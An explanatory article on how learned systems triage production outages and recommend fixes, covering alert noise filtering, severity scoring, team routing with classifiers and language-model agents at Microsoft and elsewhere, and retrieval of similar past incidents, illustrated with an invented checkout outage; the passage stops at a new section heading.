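# Automated triage and fix recommendation for production outages: how far operators can rely on learned systems

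## What an on-call engineer has to decide during an outage

Companies that run online services keep an engineer on call around the clock to deal with failures. An *incident* is an unplanned failure or degradation of a live service that someone must respond to. Sometimes the whole service goes down. More often it slows down, or fails for only some users, and the damage changes from minute to minute. The on-call engineer, or operator, has to decide whether the alarm matters, who should handle it, what broke and what to do.

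Software that learns from past incidents can now advise on each of these decisions, and some can also carry out the fix. A *recommender* is any learned system that ranks, routes or proposes actions for an incident. Google's *Incident Management Guide* recommends automating tasks such as suggesting mitigating actions where possible, so that operators can concentrate on solving the problem.

### From alert to written review

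*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of incident reports from five cloud systems, divides the standard incident lifecycle into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Permanent repair and a written review follow at a slower pace.

Detection begins with an *alert*, an automatic notice that a measurement has crossed a set limit, or with a complaint from a customer or colleague. One incident may raise many alerts. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a ticket that a Microsoft monitor opened because more than 4% of a service's calls had failed over the past hour. The ticket names the service and region, links to a written procedure, and tallies 82 failures. Most of these show only that a call to another service failed, but six show the cause, expired credentials.

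*Triage* means deciding whether an alert is real, how urgent it is, which alerts belong together and which team should act. Diagnosis is the search for the *root cause*, the fault that started the failure. A *mitigation* is an action that ends the harm to users, whether or not it removes the root cause.

Real incidents seldom pass through these stages cleanly. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, published a detailed timeline of its outage of 18 November 2025. At 11:05 its engineers changed permissions on a database. The change put duplicate rows into a file that the company's bot-detection software reads. The file grew past a fixed limit, and the software that routes traffic began to fail. Users saw errors from 11:28. An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, and engineers opened an incident call at 11:35.

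Cloudflare's engineers looked first at a storage service that had slowed down, and they suspected an attack. The suspicion was reasonable because the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on machines outside the company's network, went down at the same time by coincidence. The network kept recovering and failing because a database job rebuilt a file every five minutes and at first only sometimes built it wrongly. A bypass reduced the impact at 13:05. At 14:30, three hours after the first errors, engineers sent out a correct version of the file and most traffic flowed again. The last services recovered at 17:06. When Cloudflare published its review that day, it had not yet made permanent repairs, including stricter checks on files it generates itself.

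Engineers keep a record at each stage. According to Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, engineers there commonly open a ticket for every issue, even one that arrives by email or chat, and use it to log what they investigated and tried. Triage adds a severity level and an owning team. For kinds of incident that recur, teams write a *runbook*, a procedure for diagnosing or fixing them, which Microsoft calls a troubleshooting guide. In *AutoTSG*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues studied more than 4,000 of these guides alongside 17,000 incidents, and they describe the guides as unstructured and often incomplete. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that incidents with a guide ended sooner than those without one. Part of the difference may be that teams are more likely to write guides for problems they already know how to handle.

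The last record is the review, or postmortem, which usually covers the impact, timeline, root cause and mitigation. Many companies want the analysis finished within 36 to 48 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*. The quality of reviews varies widely. Tran and colleagues left three companies out of their collection because most of those companies' reports gave too little detail about causes and fixes. Reviews are also written with hindsight. The same researchers had to delete sentences that revealed the cause from incident summaries, because nobody knows the cause when an incident begins. Recommenders learn largely from these tickets, runbooks and reviews, so details missing from the records are also missing from what the recommenders learn.

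### Telemetry

An operator depends on *telemetry*, the data that a running system emits, to know the system's current state. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, distinguishes three main kinds. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period of time, such as error rate or processor load. Logs are timestamped messages from individual components. A trace follows a single request through every service it touches and shows how long each step took. In an online shop, a metric might show that checkouts are failing, a log might contain the error message, and a trace might show that a failed checkout spent nearly all its time waiting for the database.

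Monitoring data can mislead an engineer during an outage. *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026), a reliability engineer's appeal to academics, points out that healthy systems also produce some errors, so an error seen during an incident may be unrelated to it. An average can hide the one overloaded machine that matters. Operators can also see only what someone thought to measure. In April 2026, the social network Bluesky had an outage caused by an internal service that sent fewer than three requests a second, some of them very large. *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) explains that the service was hard to spot because Bluesky had no per-client metrics for the affected system.

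### Why mitigation comes before a full explanation

The four-stage scheme puts diagnosis before mitigation, but practitioners often reverse the order. Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* describes on-call engineers who limit the harm first and look for the root cause afterwards. Google advises operators in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the cause first, and compares them to pilots, whose first duty in an emergency is to fly the plane.

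Users suffer until the mitigation takes effect, however good the eventual explanation is, so the main measure of a response is *time to mitigation*, the time from the start of an incident until the harm to users ends. Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues (2023) report in *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* that cloud providers treat it as the main indicator of efficiency and try to keep it within 30 minutes. Cloudflare took about six times that long to restore most of its traffic.

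An article that O'Reilly, a technical publisher, produced with Google argues that it is very hard to understand failures faster, so teams should prepare "generic mitigations", actions that work against many kinds of failure. The most common is a *rollback*, which returns software or configuration to its previous version. Others are adding capacity, moving traffic to a healthy site and blocking a troublesome user. Hochstein says that during an incident engineers undo a recent change merely because its timing matches the trouble, which is much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging.

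Bluesky's outage is an extreme case of having to restore service before the root cause is known. An internal service sometimes requested 15,000 to 20,000 posts at once, and the code opened cache connections for all of them simultaneously. This used up the available ports, the numbered endpoints a machine needs for its connections. Calabro spent a weekend looking for the cause but didn't find it. On Monday, a feedback loop took the service down intermittently for about half its users over some eight hours. Calabro ended the outage by having each connection start from a randomly chosen local address, which made many more ports available, and said the fix was "insane but did the job". The root cause was not found until Wednesday.

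Acting early still takes some diagnosis. In O'Reilly's example, an operator moves traffic away from a server where a new release is causing errors, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next server receives the release. A wrong guess can also do harm. At Bluesky, the overloaded program kept running out of memory and restarting, and each restart made the port shortage worse.

### What causes incidents, and what ends them

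Two studies of Microsoft services give the most detailed breakdown. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, examined severe incidents in a cloud service with hundreds of millions of users. According to Satarin's 2023 talk of the same title, they studied 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, all with a complete postmortem. Chen and colleagues examined severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, using data from June 2020 to February 2024, but company policy kept them from publishing the number of incidents.

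| Root cause | Teams (Ghosh and colleagues) | Generative AI services (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | 21.5% |
| Configuration | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | 27.2% (includes network and storage) |
| Failure of a dependency | 16.4% | no separate class |
| Deployment error | 13.2% | no separate class |
| Database or network | 10.5% | no separate class |
| Authentication | 4.6% | no separate class |
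| Incorrect use by customers | no separate class | 14.1% |
| Operation error | no separate class | 12.7% |

The columns are only roughly comparable. For instance, Chen and colleagues count expired credentials as an operation error, while the Teams study has a class for authentication failures. Even within Microsoft Azure, teams labelled root causes from separate lists with ambiguous and incomplete categories, according to *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Still, no single kind of fault accounts for as much as a third of incidents in either the Chen or the Teams study.

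In other records, recent changes play a larger part. The *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors caused most of the outages that Azure and Google Cloud reported in 2020. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of reviews from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37% of outages to new software releases and 31% to new configuration releases. Google counted triggers, the events that set off an outage, so its figures do not contradict the Microsoft studies. A release can trigger an outage by exposing a bug that had been in the code for years. It therefore helps an operator to ask early what changed last.

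The fixes differ from the causes. In the Teams study, rollbacks ended 22.4% of incidents and infrastructure changes, such as added capacity, ended 21.1%. Configuration repairs ended 13.2% and code repairs only 7.9%, so nearly 80% of incidents ended without either. Microsoft's own summary, *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues), applies the 80% only to incidents caused by code or configuration, but the breakdown of fixes is consistent with applying it to all incidents. In the generative AI services, code repairs ended 7.6% of incidents and rollbacks 15.2%. Another 19.7% cleared up without intervention, which complicates learning from tickets because whatever an operator did last before such a recovery can look like the fix.

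Mitigation can also be slow after engineers have identified the cause. In about 30% of the Teams incidents, poor documentation, weak procedures or slow manual and deployment steps delayed mitigation even then. Complex root causes delayed it in only 7.2%. A recommender that only identified the right fault would have done little to speed up mitigation in the larger group.

### The kinds of recommender

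Recommenders come in four main kinds:

- A classifier assigns an incident to one of a fixed set of labels, such as the team that should handle it.
- A retrieval system finds the stored tickets or documents most like the present incident.
- A fine-tuned language model, which is a general text model with extra training on a company's past incidents, writes out a likely cause or fix.
- An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing its next step.

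Many products combine triage and fix recommendation. Hochstein, who works with such tools, calls them hit-and-miss because they sometimes find the problem and are sometimes far off, and their output gives little indication of whether it is right. A suggested diagnosis therefore adds another ambiguous signal for an operator who already has too many.

### A worked example: checkout errors at 02:10

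In an invented outage at an online shop, an alert wakes the operator at 02:10. The share of checkout requests that fail has risen from 0.1% to 12%, and the number of requests has doubled. The telemetry also shows that a colleague deployed a new version of the payment service at 01:55 and that the shop lost a cache node at 02:08. A cache node is a machine that holds copies of frequently used data so that the database does not have to supply them every time.

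| Explanation | Evidence for it | Fix it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bad deployment | New payment software went live 15 minutes before the alert | Roll back the payment service |
| Lost cache | The node disappeared two minutes before the alert | Restore the cache |
| Real demand | Requests have doubled | Add servers |

The true cause is the lost cache, though an operator who goes by Google's figures on triggers would suspect the deployment, and one who looks at the request count might suspect a sale or a burst of publicity. Without the cache, the database has to handle many more queries, and it slows down. Customers' apps time out after a few seconds and send the request again. These *retries* account for all the extra requests, and the shop has no more customers than usual. The total can double while only 12% fail because many of the abandoned attempts still finish, too late to be of use,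 and count as requests but not as errors.

A rollback would therefore not fix the errors, and extra servers could make matters worse by sending the database more queries. In other outages, though, the same symptom can call for more capacity. After Cloudflare fixed the original fault by restoring its file, a backlog of login attempts, swollen by retries, overwhelmed its customer dashboard. Engineers brought the dashboard back by adding capacity.

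## Triage: is the alert real, how urgent is it and who should handle it

At 02:10 the shop's operator has one alert, about failed checkouts. Others soon follow, about slow database queries and the lost cache node. Before looking for a cause, the operator has to triage them by deciding which alerts are real, how urgent they are, which belong together and who should handle them. Researchers often use "triage" for the last of these decisions alone. *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) defines it as assigning an incident report to a suitable team.

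Triage can succeed before anyone knows the cause. Suppose the shop's storage team runs both the database and the cache. An engineer who sees only slow queries would be right to call that team, which can then discover that the cache is gone. In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) made it a design goal to route incidents at Microsoft before finding their cause. They argue that automatic methods for finding causes are hard to extend to a whole cloud because they depend on the details of each application.

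### Telling real alerts from noise

Most alerts at a large company need no response. For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems fired at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Some noise was persistent, usually because an engineer had set a limit so low that normal fluctuations crossed it. Other noise was periodic, such as the burst of alerts when a machine restarted on schedule each night. Engineers write the alert rules by hand and seldom revisit them, and one system had 59,607 rules.

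The AlertGuardian filter learns from timing which alerts are probably noise. It splits the alert history into one-minute windows, adds an artificial alert to every window, and counts how often each pair of alerts occurs together. A real alert that nearly always accompanies the artificial one must be firing nearly all the time, so it is probably noise. The model also compares alerts by their attributes, after replacing machine identifiers with a placeholder so that the same problem looks the same on different machines. Yu and colleagues used a small graph model for this step because a language model would be too slow and expensive at such volumes.

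The filter removed between 93.8% and 95.5% of alerts on four services, and the company has run it for more than a year. These rates don't show whether a few real alerts were among those removed. A fault left unrepaired for weeks also triggers alerts in every window. Fixing the alert rules would prevent some of the noise, but is harder to automate. Language-model agents revised 1,174 rules, and engineers accepted 375 of the changes.

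### Setting the severity

Severity determines how soon engineers must respond to an incident. Microsoft uses five levels, from 0 (worst) to 4 (mildest), based on potential impact on users. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) explains that Microsoft's incident system phones an engineer for levels 0 to 2, while a level 4 incident can typically wait two or three days.

Simple severity rules can badly misjudge an outage. In the invented outage, 12% of checkouts fail, but checkouts are a small part of the shop's traffic. A rule based on the whole site's error rate might score the incident as minor because that rate barely changes, even though the shop is losing sales every minute.

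Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Incidental are the Incidents?*, studied 18 services at a multinational company and found that many reported incidents did not matter. Their model, DeepIP, an early learned system for ranking incidents by whether they matter, had an AUC of 0.808, against 0.624 for the best alternative. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen incident that matters above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5. DeepIP therefore put about one such pair in five in the wrong order. That is good enough for sorting a queue that engineers will read to the end, but not for deciding which incidents nobody needs to see.

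### Grouping alerts into incidents

One fault often sets off many monitors, and each can open its own ticket. Tickets with a shared cause tend to arrive at about the same time or from nearby locations. Rule-based grouping therefore merges alerts that arrive within a few minutes of each other and share chosen attributes, such as service and region.

Such a rule would merge repeated checkout alerts at the shop but keep the checkout, database and cache alerts apart, because they name different services. A looser rule that merged all alerts within five minutes would join them, along with any unrelated alert that fired in that time.

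Learned grouping is meant to identify services that fail together. *Graph-based Incident Aggregation for Large-Scale Online Service Systems* (2021) describes GRLIA, a system that learns from past failures that spread from one service to others. For each type of incident, it learns a list of numbers that reflects the incident's timing and its position in the network of services. Incidents with similar numbers probably belong together. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) addresses the same problem for services that depend on one another, and notes that engineers already working on a linked incident can help identify the right team for a new one.

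Splitting one issue into several incidents wastes time, and so does grouping unrelated incidents together. Gao and colleagues read 200 incidents that had moved between teams. In 20 of them, a single issue had triggered several incidents, and several teams investigated in parallel until one found the cause. In other cases, engineers wrongly attached a new incident to an open problem, and the team handling that problem had to show that the two were unrelated. The risk of this second error is greatest when a new fault begins before the first has ended.

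### Finding the owning team

How much a routing system can help depends on how often incidents are sent to the wrong team without it. In a 2019 survey of 20 Microsoft services by Chen and colleagues, engineers reassigned between 4% and 92% of incidents at least once, depending on the service, and more than 40% in five of them. *Continuous Incident Triage for Large-Scale Online Service Systems*, a companion study of eight services by Chen, He and colleagues the same year, found that the first assignment was wrong 27.3% of the time on average. Discussion about who should own an incident took up about 30% of the time to mitigation.

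Some newer services route incidents much more accurately. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* found that 90.7% of monitor-detected incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services reached the right team first time, partly because the ticket title includes the failing service's name. Engineers reassigned 14.3% of the incidents that people had detected. A recommender is most useful when the ticket doesn't already name the responsible team, as with a customer complaint or a fault that first shows up in another team's service. In 122 of Gao and colleagues' 200 cases, engineers needlessly involved at least one team because the broken service depended on that team's component.

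#### Text classifiers

The oldest learned approach trains a model on past tickets, treating the team that resolved each one as the correct answer. Microsoft deployed one such system, DeepTriage, in October 2017. It reads a ticket's title, summary and first three discussion entries, along with details such as the device and data centre. Each of sixteen models then suggests five teams, with a confidence score for each team. Most of the models are decision-tree classifiers, one is a neural network and one looks for similar past tickets. The system ranks teams by the highest score any model gave them and shows the engineer the top five.

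Pham and colleagues trained DeepTriage on six months of incidents from more than 4,000 teams and tested it on the next three days. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its suggestions that are right) and recall (the share of correct answers it finds), was 82.9%. The system was built to include the right team in a list of five, and the researchers describe the performance of its first choice alone as modest. That matters little to an engineer choosing from the list, but an automatic router has to pick one team. Some teams wrote their own routing rules and used DeepTriage's first choice only when no rule applied, which raised accuracy above 90%.

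DeepCT, the system in the companion study, is based on the observation that tickets from monitors are terse and the useful information arrives as engineers discuss them. A neural network turns the ticket text and each comment into a list of numbers. A second network processes the comments in order, gives little weight to irrelevant ones and updates its choice of team after each. On 14 Microsoft services, average accuracy rose from 64.1% with one comment to 72.9% with five. This improvement takes time, because people have to investigate and write the comments while the incident continues.

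#### One model per team

Gao and colleagues argued that no single model could keep up with every team's systems. They proposed a separate model for each team, called a Scout, to classify whether that team is responsible. They built the first for Azure's physical networking team, which engineers often suspect because almost everything depends on the network.

The networking Scout finds the names of servers, switches and clusters in the ticket. It then fetches the last two hours of monitoring data for those components and summarises it in statistics such as averages and extremes. A classifier trained on past incidents uses these statistics to give a yes or no, with a confidence score and an explanation. For new or unusual incidents, which have too few past examples to learn from, the Scout instead looks for sudden changes in the data. The process takes about two minutes.

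Over nine months of incidents, the Scout reached 97.5% precision and 97.7% recall, compared with 87.2% and 91.9% for Microsoft's existing process. The test left out tickets that named no recognisable component, which the Scout cannot handle. Gao and colleagues estimated from old logs that the Scout would have shortened mitigation for 65% of misrouted incidents. They had to estimate this because the Scout only made suggestions and did not redirect incidents.

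#### Language models

Language models can interpret a ticket even when no earlier ticket used the same wording. *Large Language Models Can Provide Accurate and Interpretable Incident Triage* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, COMET, which ran on several Microsoft services for over six months. COMET filters out unimportant log lines and uses a language model to extract the keywords that matter for routing. Wang and colleagues reported better accuracy and a shorter time to mitigation.

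*Triangle* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also from Microsoft, describes a system that adds retrieval and live evidence. A language model first rewrites the ticket in the vocabulary of the company's team documents. The system then shortlists teams that resolved the most similar past tickets and teams whose documents match the problem. An agent for each shortlisted team searches that team's logs and shares a summary, and then the agents vote. If one team wins a majority, it gets the incident. Otherwise the system draws up a new shortlist, for up to five rounds.

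In a test on three months of incidents, Triangle chose the right team on the first attempt for 54.7% of incidents and within five attempts for 91.7%. DeepCT scored 43.4% and 67.6% on the same incidents, well below the results in its own study, so accuracy figures from different companies or years are hard to compare. Log searches contributed most to Triangle's result, and without them its five-attempt score fell to 65.8%, which suggests that tickets often lack the facts needed to route them.

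Across six teams that used Triangle in production, first-assignment accuracy ranged from 64% to 97%. The time for an incident to reach the right team fell by 18% to 91% compared with the three months before. Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of time saved, which also depends on how slow routing was beforehand. The team with the smallest saving had 92% accuracy, compared with 82% for the team with the largest. Microsoft Azure's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes a simpler version in which an agent for a single team accepts or rejects incoming incidents. Six teams were using it by January 2025, with 90% accuracy, and one cut its time to mitigation by 38%.

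More recently, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Triage*, tried to make the reasoning reusable. They observe that a new incident rarely matches an old one from start to finish, but single steps in the old reasoning often apply again. Their system extracts these steps as short rules and shows them to the receiving team to justify the assignment. They report accuracy ten percentage points higher after the system had run on Azure for more than six months.

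Some systems sold as triage do more than route alerts. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes agents at Adobe whose work is mostly diagnosis. They search logs, consult runbooks and recent code changes, and name the faulty component. Over twelve weeks and 250 alerts, the agents took an average of 2.3 minutes to reach a usable explanation, compared with 18.4 minutes for engineers working by hand on similar earlier alerts. The agents named the right component 88.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the engineers.

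The two groups handled different alerts, which may explain part of the difference. One type of alert, about badly formatted web content, fired 72 times in twelve weeks. If those are among the 250, more than a quarter of the test was the same problem repeated. Bursts of alerts, which large outages produce, slowed the agents down because Adobe's log system limits how many searches it accepts.

Most of these systems leave the final decision to an engineer. Pham and colleagues hesitated to automate routing fully because nobody would then correct a wrong first choice. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, 2026) still find stronger evidence for systems that read and advise than for those that act.

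### What a wrong assignment costs

The value of better routing is easy to estimate. Suppose the right team accepts an incident within 5 minutes, and a wrong assignment adds 40 minutes before the right team gets it. If routing is correct with probability *p*, the expected delay in minutes is

5 + (1 − *p*) × 40

The average wait is 13 minutes at 80% accuracy and 9 minutes at 90%. Each extra percentage point of accuracy shortens the average by 24 seconds, although any single incident waits either 5 minutes or 45.

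The formula assumes that the second assignment is always right. If every attempt instead has the same chance *p* of being right, the expected number of wrong assignments is (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the delay becomes 15 minutes at 80% accuracy and about 9.4 minutes at 90%. Allowing for repeated errors therefore adds more delay when the router is less accurate.

A delay of 45 minutes is nine times the 5-minute delay, which is close to the average in the 2019 survey, where reassignment multiplied the time to reach the right team by about ten. Later papers, including *DeepTriage*, quote this as a tenfold increase in time to mitigation, which is a much larger claim. Gao and colleagues found separately that misrouted networking incidents took ten times as long to resolve, but they warn that such incidents may be harder to begin with.

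The risk of misrouting also varies with severity. The table combines the survey's average reassignment rates with the invented delays of 5 and 40 minutes.

| Severity level | Incidents reassigned | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst) | 1.4% | 5.6 minutes |
| 1 | 41.4% | 21.6 minutes |
| 2 | 27.8% | 16.1 minutes |
| 3 | 26.3% | 15.5 minutes |
| 4 (mildest) | 14.8% | 10.9 minutes |

Apart from level 0, more severe incidents are more likely to go to the wrong team. Better routing does little for the most severe incidents because every team joins the response anyway. For incidents involving the networking team, Gao and colleagues estimated that perfect routing would shorten mitigation time by 47.4% at medium severity and 32% at low severity, but by only 0.15% at high severity.

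### Where routing and scoring break down

A classifier has little to learn from when a team has few past tickets. In Azure, the number of incidents per team over six months ranged from one to hundreds of thousands. Pham and colleagues merged the rare teams into a single class, "Other", because poor results on them would hardly affect the overall score. A model trained this way can never assign an incident to a specific rare team. DeepTriage partly makes up for this by searching for similar tickets, which can work with a handful of examples. Triangle can use a new team's documents before the team has any tickets, though vague documents were a common cause of its mistakes.

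After a reorganisation, old tickets point to teams that no longer own the service. One engineer told Pham and colleagues that teams changed so often that it was still hard to find the right one, even with the tool's suggestions. DeepTriage gives recent tickets more weight, and its developers retrain it regularly. In Triangle, a team only needs to update its document, but the shortlist is drawn from past tickets and can still contain the old owner.

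Some labels are wrong from the start. Gao and colleagues found tickets that one team had closed although another had found the cause. They retrained the Scout with extra weight on incidents it had misclassified, so these false labels pushed it further towards the wrong answer. Even with frequent retraining, the Scout's accuracy fell to 50% during a few weeks of a two-year period.

Two teams can also share responsibility for a fault. At the shop, the storage team can restore the cache, but the app team controls the retries that are overloading the database. A classifier that must pick one team will leave the other out, and the training data will label only the team that closes the ticket as correct. DeepTriage's F1 score fell to 74.1% on incidents that had moved between teams at least twice, many of which needed several teams to investigate together. Separate Scouts could flag both teams.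 But if no Scout flags the incident, perhaps because the responsible team has never built one, the system has nowhere to send it.

The most dangerous error is to score a severe incident as minor, and average accuracy barely reflects it. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 incidents are severe, and that a system scores all the minor ones correctly but only five of the severe ones. Its accuracy is 99.5%, even though it missed half the severe incidents. If each of the five missed incidents then waits eight hours until someone starts work in the morning, the average delay across all 1,000 incidents rises by only 2.4 minutes. Improving routing from 80% to 90% reduces the average delay by 4 minutes, which more than offsets that rise, so a company that watched only the average could conclude that its triage had improved.

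Security teams, who also have to sort real alerts from harmless ones, have seen this pattern in practice. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a language-model system on 1,247 security alerts. Of the alerts it dismissed, 99.3% were harmless. It caught 217 of 220 alerts from the two most common types of attack, but missed all three from one rarer type and one of two from another. The researchers caution that these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions about the rare types.

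The same problem limits any test of severity scoring. The key measure is the share of truly severe incidents that the system scores as severe, but severe incidents are rare. If a system catches nine of the ten severe incidents in a test, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

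## Similarity: finding a fix in past incidents

An engineer with years on call often recognises an outage and remembers what ended the last one like it. A retrieval system searches written records for similar incidents. It either shows the operator the most similar tickets or passes them to a language model that writes a suggested fix.

### How a search finds similar tickets

The simplest search looks for shared words, but engineers describe the same problem in different ways. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which describes a diagnosis tool for server clusters, gives the example of a log line that reads "cannot allocate memory". A search for "oomkilled" would miss it, although both refer to a program running out of memory.

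Most systems therefore turn each ticket into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents what the text means. An *embedding model* does the conversion. It has learned from a very large number of paired texts to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, describe a typical version, which they tested on 101,308 incidents at one of the largest cloud providers:

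1. A program deletes images and long error traces from each past ticket, and a language model condenses the rest. This cut one ticket from 864 tokens (words or parts of words) to 89.
2. An embedding model turns the ticket's title and summary into 768 numbers.
3. An index stores the vectors of all past tickets.
4. When a new incident arrives, the same embedding model converts its description, and the index returns the tickets whose vectors lie closest.

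"Closest" here means the shortest straight-line distance. The software squares the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The index holds compressed vectors, which makes the search slightly less exact but lets one server search billions of them.

Here is the calculation for the shop's outage, with vectors of three numbers instead of 768. Suppose the numbers measure how much a ticket is about failed checkouts, extra traffic and problems with stored data, although the numbers in a real vector have no such plain meaning. The 02:10 alert mentions only failed checkouts and doubled requests, so its vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0.0). The shop has three past tickets. The table turns each distance *d* into a similarity score of 1 / (1 + *d*), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the distance grows.

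| Past ticket | Vector | Distance | Similarity | Recorded fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash sale doubled traffic, 10 days ago | (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.77 | Added servers |
| Faulty payment release, 2 days ago | (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.59 | Rolled back the release |
| Lost cache node, 8 months ago | (0.2, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.53 | Restored the cache |

The flash sale incident ranks first because it also had failed checkouts and doubled traffic. But the extra requests then came from customers, and tonight's are retries, so adding servers is the wrong fix. The ticket with the right fix ranks last because tonight's alert doesn't mention the cache.

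The simplest recommender lists these tickets with their fixes. Another adds up the scores of all tickets that record the same fix. If the shop had a second rollback ticket with a score of 0.50, rolling back would total 1.09 and overtake adding servers.

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the 20 past tickets most similar to a new incident, each with its recorded cause, and asked it for the new incident's cause. They scored the answers by how closely the text matched what engineers had written. Scores were about 41% higher with the 20 most similar tickets than with 20 random ones. Using about 160 tickets instead of 20 lowered scores by roughly 10%, probably because many of the added tickets were irrelevant.

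For an incident about a blocked cable repair, the model gave the right cause in almost the same words as a retrieved ticket. A model that copies this closely can just as easily copy a cause from the nearest ticket when that cause is wrong.

### Two early systems at Microsoft

Two Microsoft projects from 2023 shaped much of the later work. They used language models that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but their methods and the problems they ran into are still relevant.

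#### Fine-tuning on past incidents

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of language models on production incidents. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on past incidents, so the models relied on what they had learned in training rather than looking up tickets. The data covered 44,340 incidents from 1,759 services. The models received only the title and summary from when an incident was opened, and had to write its root cause or a mitigation.

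The researchers scored the results by text overlap and by asking the engineers who had handled the incidents (the incident owners) to rate correctness from 1 to 5. BLEU-4 measures how many runs of one to four words the output shares with the engineers' text, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Both overlap scores range from 0 to 100. RoBERTa, in the last column, is a much smaller and older language model.

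| Measure | GPT-3.5 | Largest GPT-3 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, root cause | 4.24 | 3.34 | 4.21 |
| BLEU-4, mitigation | 6.76 | 5.54 | 4.44 |
| ROUGE-L, root cause | 11.43 | 8.53 | 12.83 |
| ROUGE-L, mitigation | 10.22 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| Owners' rating, root cause | 2.56 | 2.88 | 1.56 |
| Owners' rating, mitigation | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.60 |

Text overlap was a poor guide to usefulness. RoBERTa's overlap scores for root causes were as good as GPT-3.5's because it wrote stock sentences that share words with many tickets. It produced only 160 different causes for 2,621 incidents and four different mitigations for 1,780. Across the models, the correlation between overlap scores and owners' ratings ranged from −0.42 to +0.62, with no consistent pattern.

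Only 25 owners gave ratings, and they rated the best of five suggestions from each GPT model but RoBERTa's only suggestion. Even with that advantage, the GPT models' average ratings were close to the middle of the scale. One owner worried that a wrong suggestion could prolong an investigation.

Adding the true root cause to the input helped the models suggest a fix. In a test by Ahmed and colleagues on 166 incidents, it raised GPT-3.5's BLEU-4 score for mitigations from 6.8 to 8.6.

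Zhang and colleagues later compared fine-tuning with retrieval, which can use new tickets without retraining. The owners of 28 incidents rated GPT-4 with 20 retrieved tickets at 2.47 for correctness, compared with 1.72 for a fine-tuned GPT-3. Much of that gain probably came from GPT-4 being a stronger model, because a GPT-3.5 model with retrieved tickets scored only 1.69.

#### RCACopilot

RCACopilot, described in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023), gathers evidence before it searches past incidents. Engineers first write a *handler* for each type of alert, a small workflow that collects the relevant logs, metrics and error messages. In one incident, the alert showed only that one mail server could not connect to another. The handler also counted open sockets, the endpoints that programs use for network connections.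 The connection failed because a single program held 14,923 of the machine's 15,276 open sockets.

RCACopilot turns the collected evidence into a vector and compares the present incident *a* with each past incident *b*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + distance(*a*, *b*)) × *e*^(−α × |T(*a*) − T(*b*)|)

The first part is the score in the shop's table. The second discounts old incidents. T is an incident's date, and α controls how fast the discount grows. Chen and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.3. The system picks the most similar incidents from five different cause categories, summarises them, and prompts GPT-4 to pick the one with the same cause as the present incident. GPT-4 can instead pick "Unseen incident" and propose a new category.

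If T counts days, an incident loses half its weight every 2.3 days. At the shop, the score of the ten-day-old sale would fall from 0.77 to 0.04 and that of the two-day-old faulty release from 0.59 to 0.32, so the leading suggestion would become a rollback, which is still the wrong fix. The lost cache, at eight months old, would score practically zero. All three of the shop's tickets would still reach the language model, but at a company with thousands of tickets, the lost-cache ticket would be left out even though it is the right match.

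Such a steep discount suited the Microsoft email service on which Chen and colleagues tested RCACopilot, because 93.8% of recurring incidents there came back within 20 days. It would be a bad choice for a fault that returns once a year.

The evaluation used 653 incidents from a year of that service, with a quarter held back for testing. RCACopilot predicted the cause category with a micro-F1 score of up to 0.766. Common categories dominate this score because it counts every incident equally. The macro-F1 score, which gives each category the same weight, was 0.533, so the system did much worse on rare causes. Even a correct category doesn't tell operators how to fix the problem, although some handlers suggest a fix, such as restarting a service. More than 30 Microsoft teams had adopted the evidence-gathering part, which had been in use for over four years, but the prediction part was much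 newer.

### Searching again as evidence arrives

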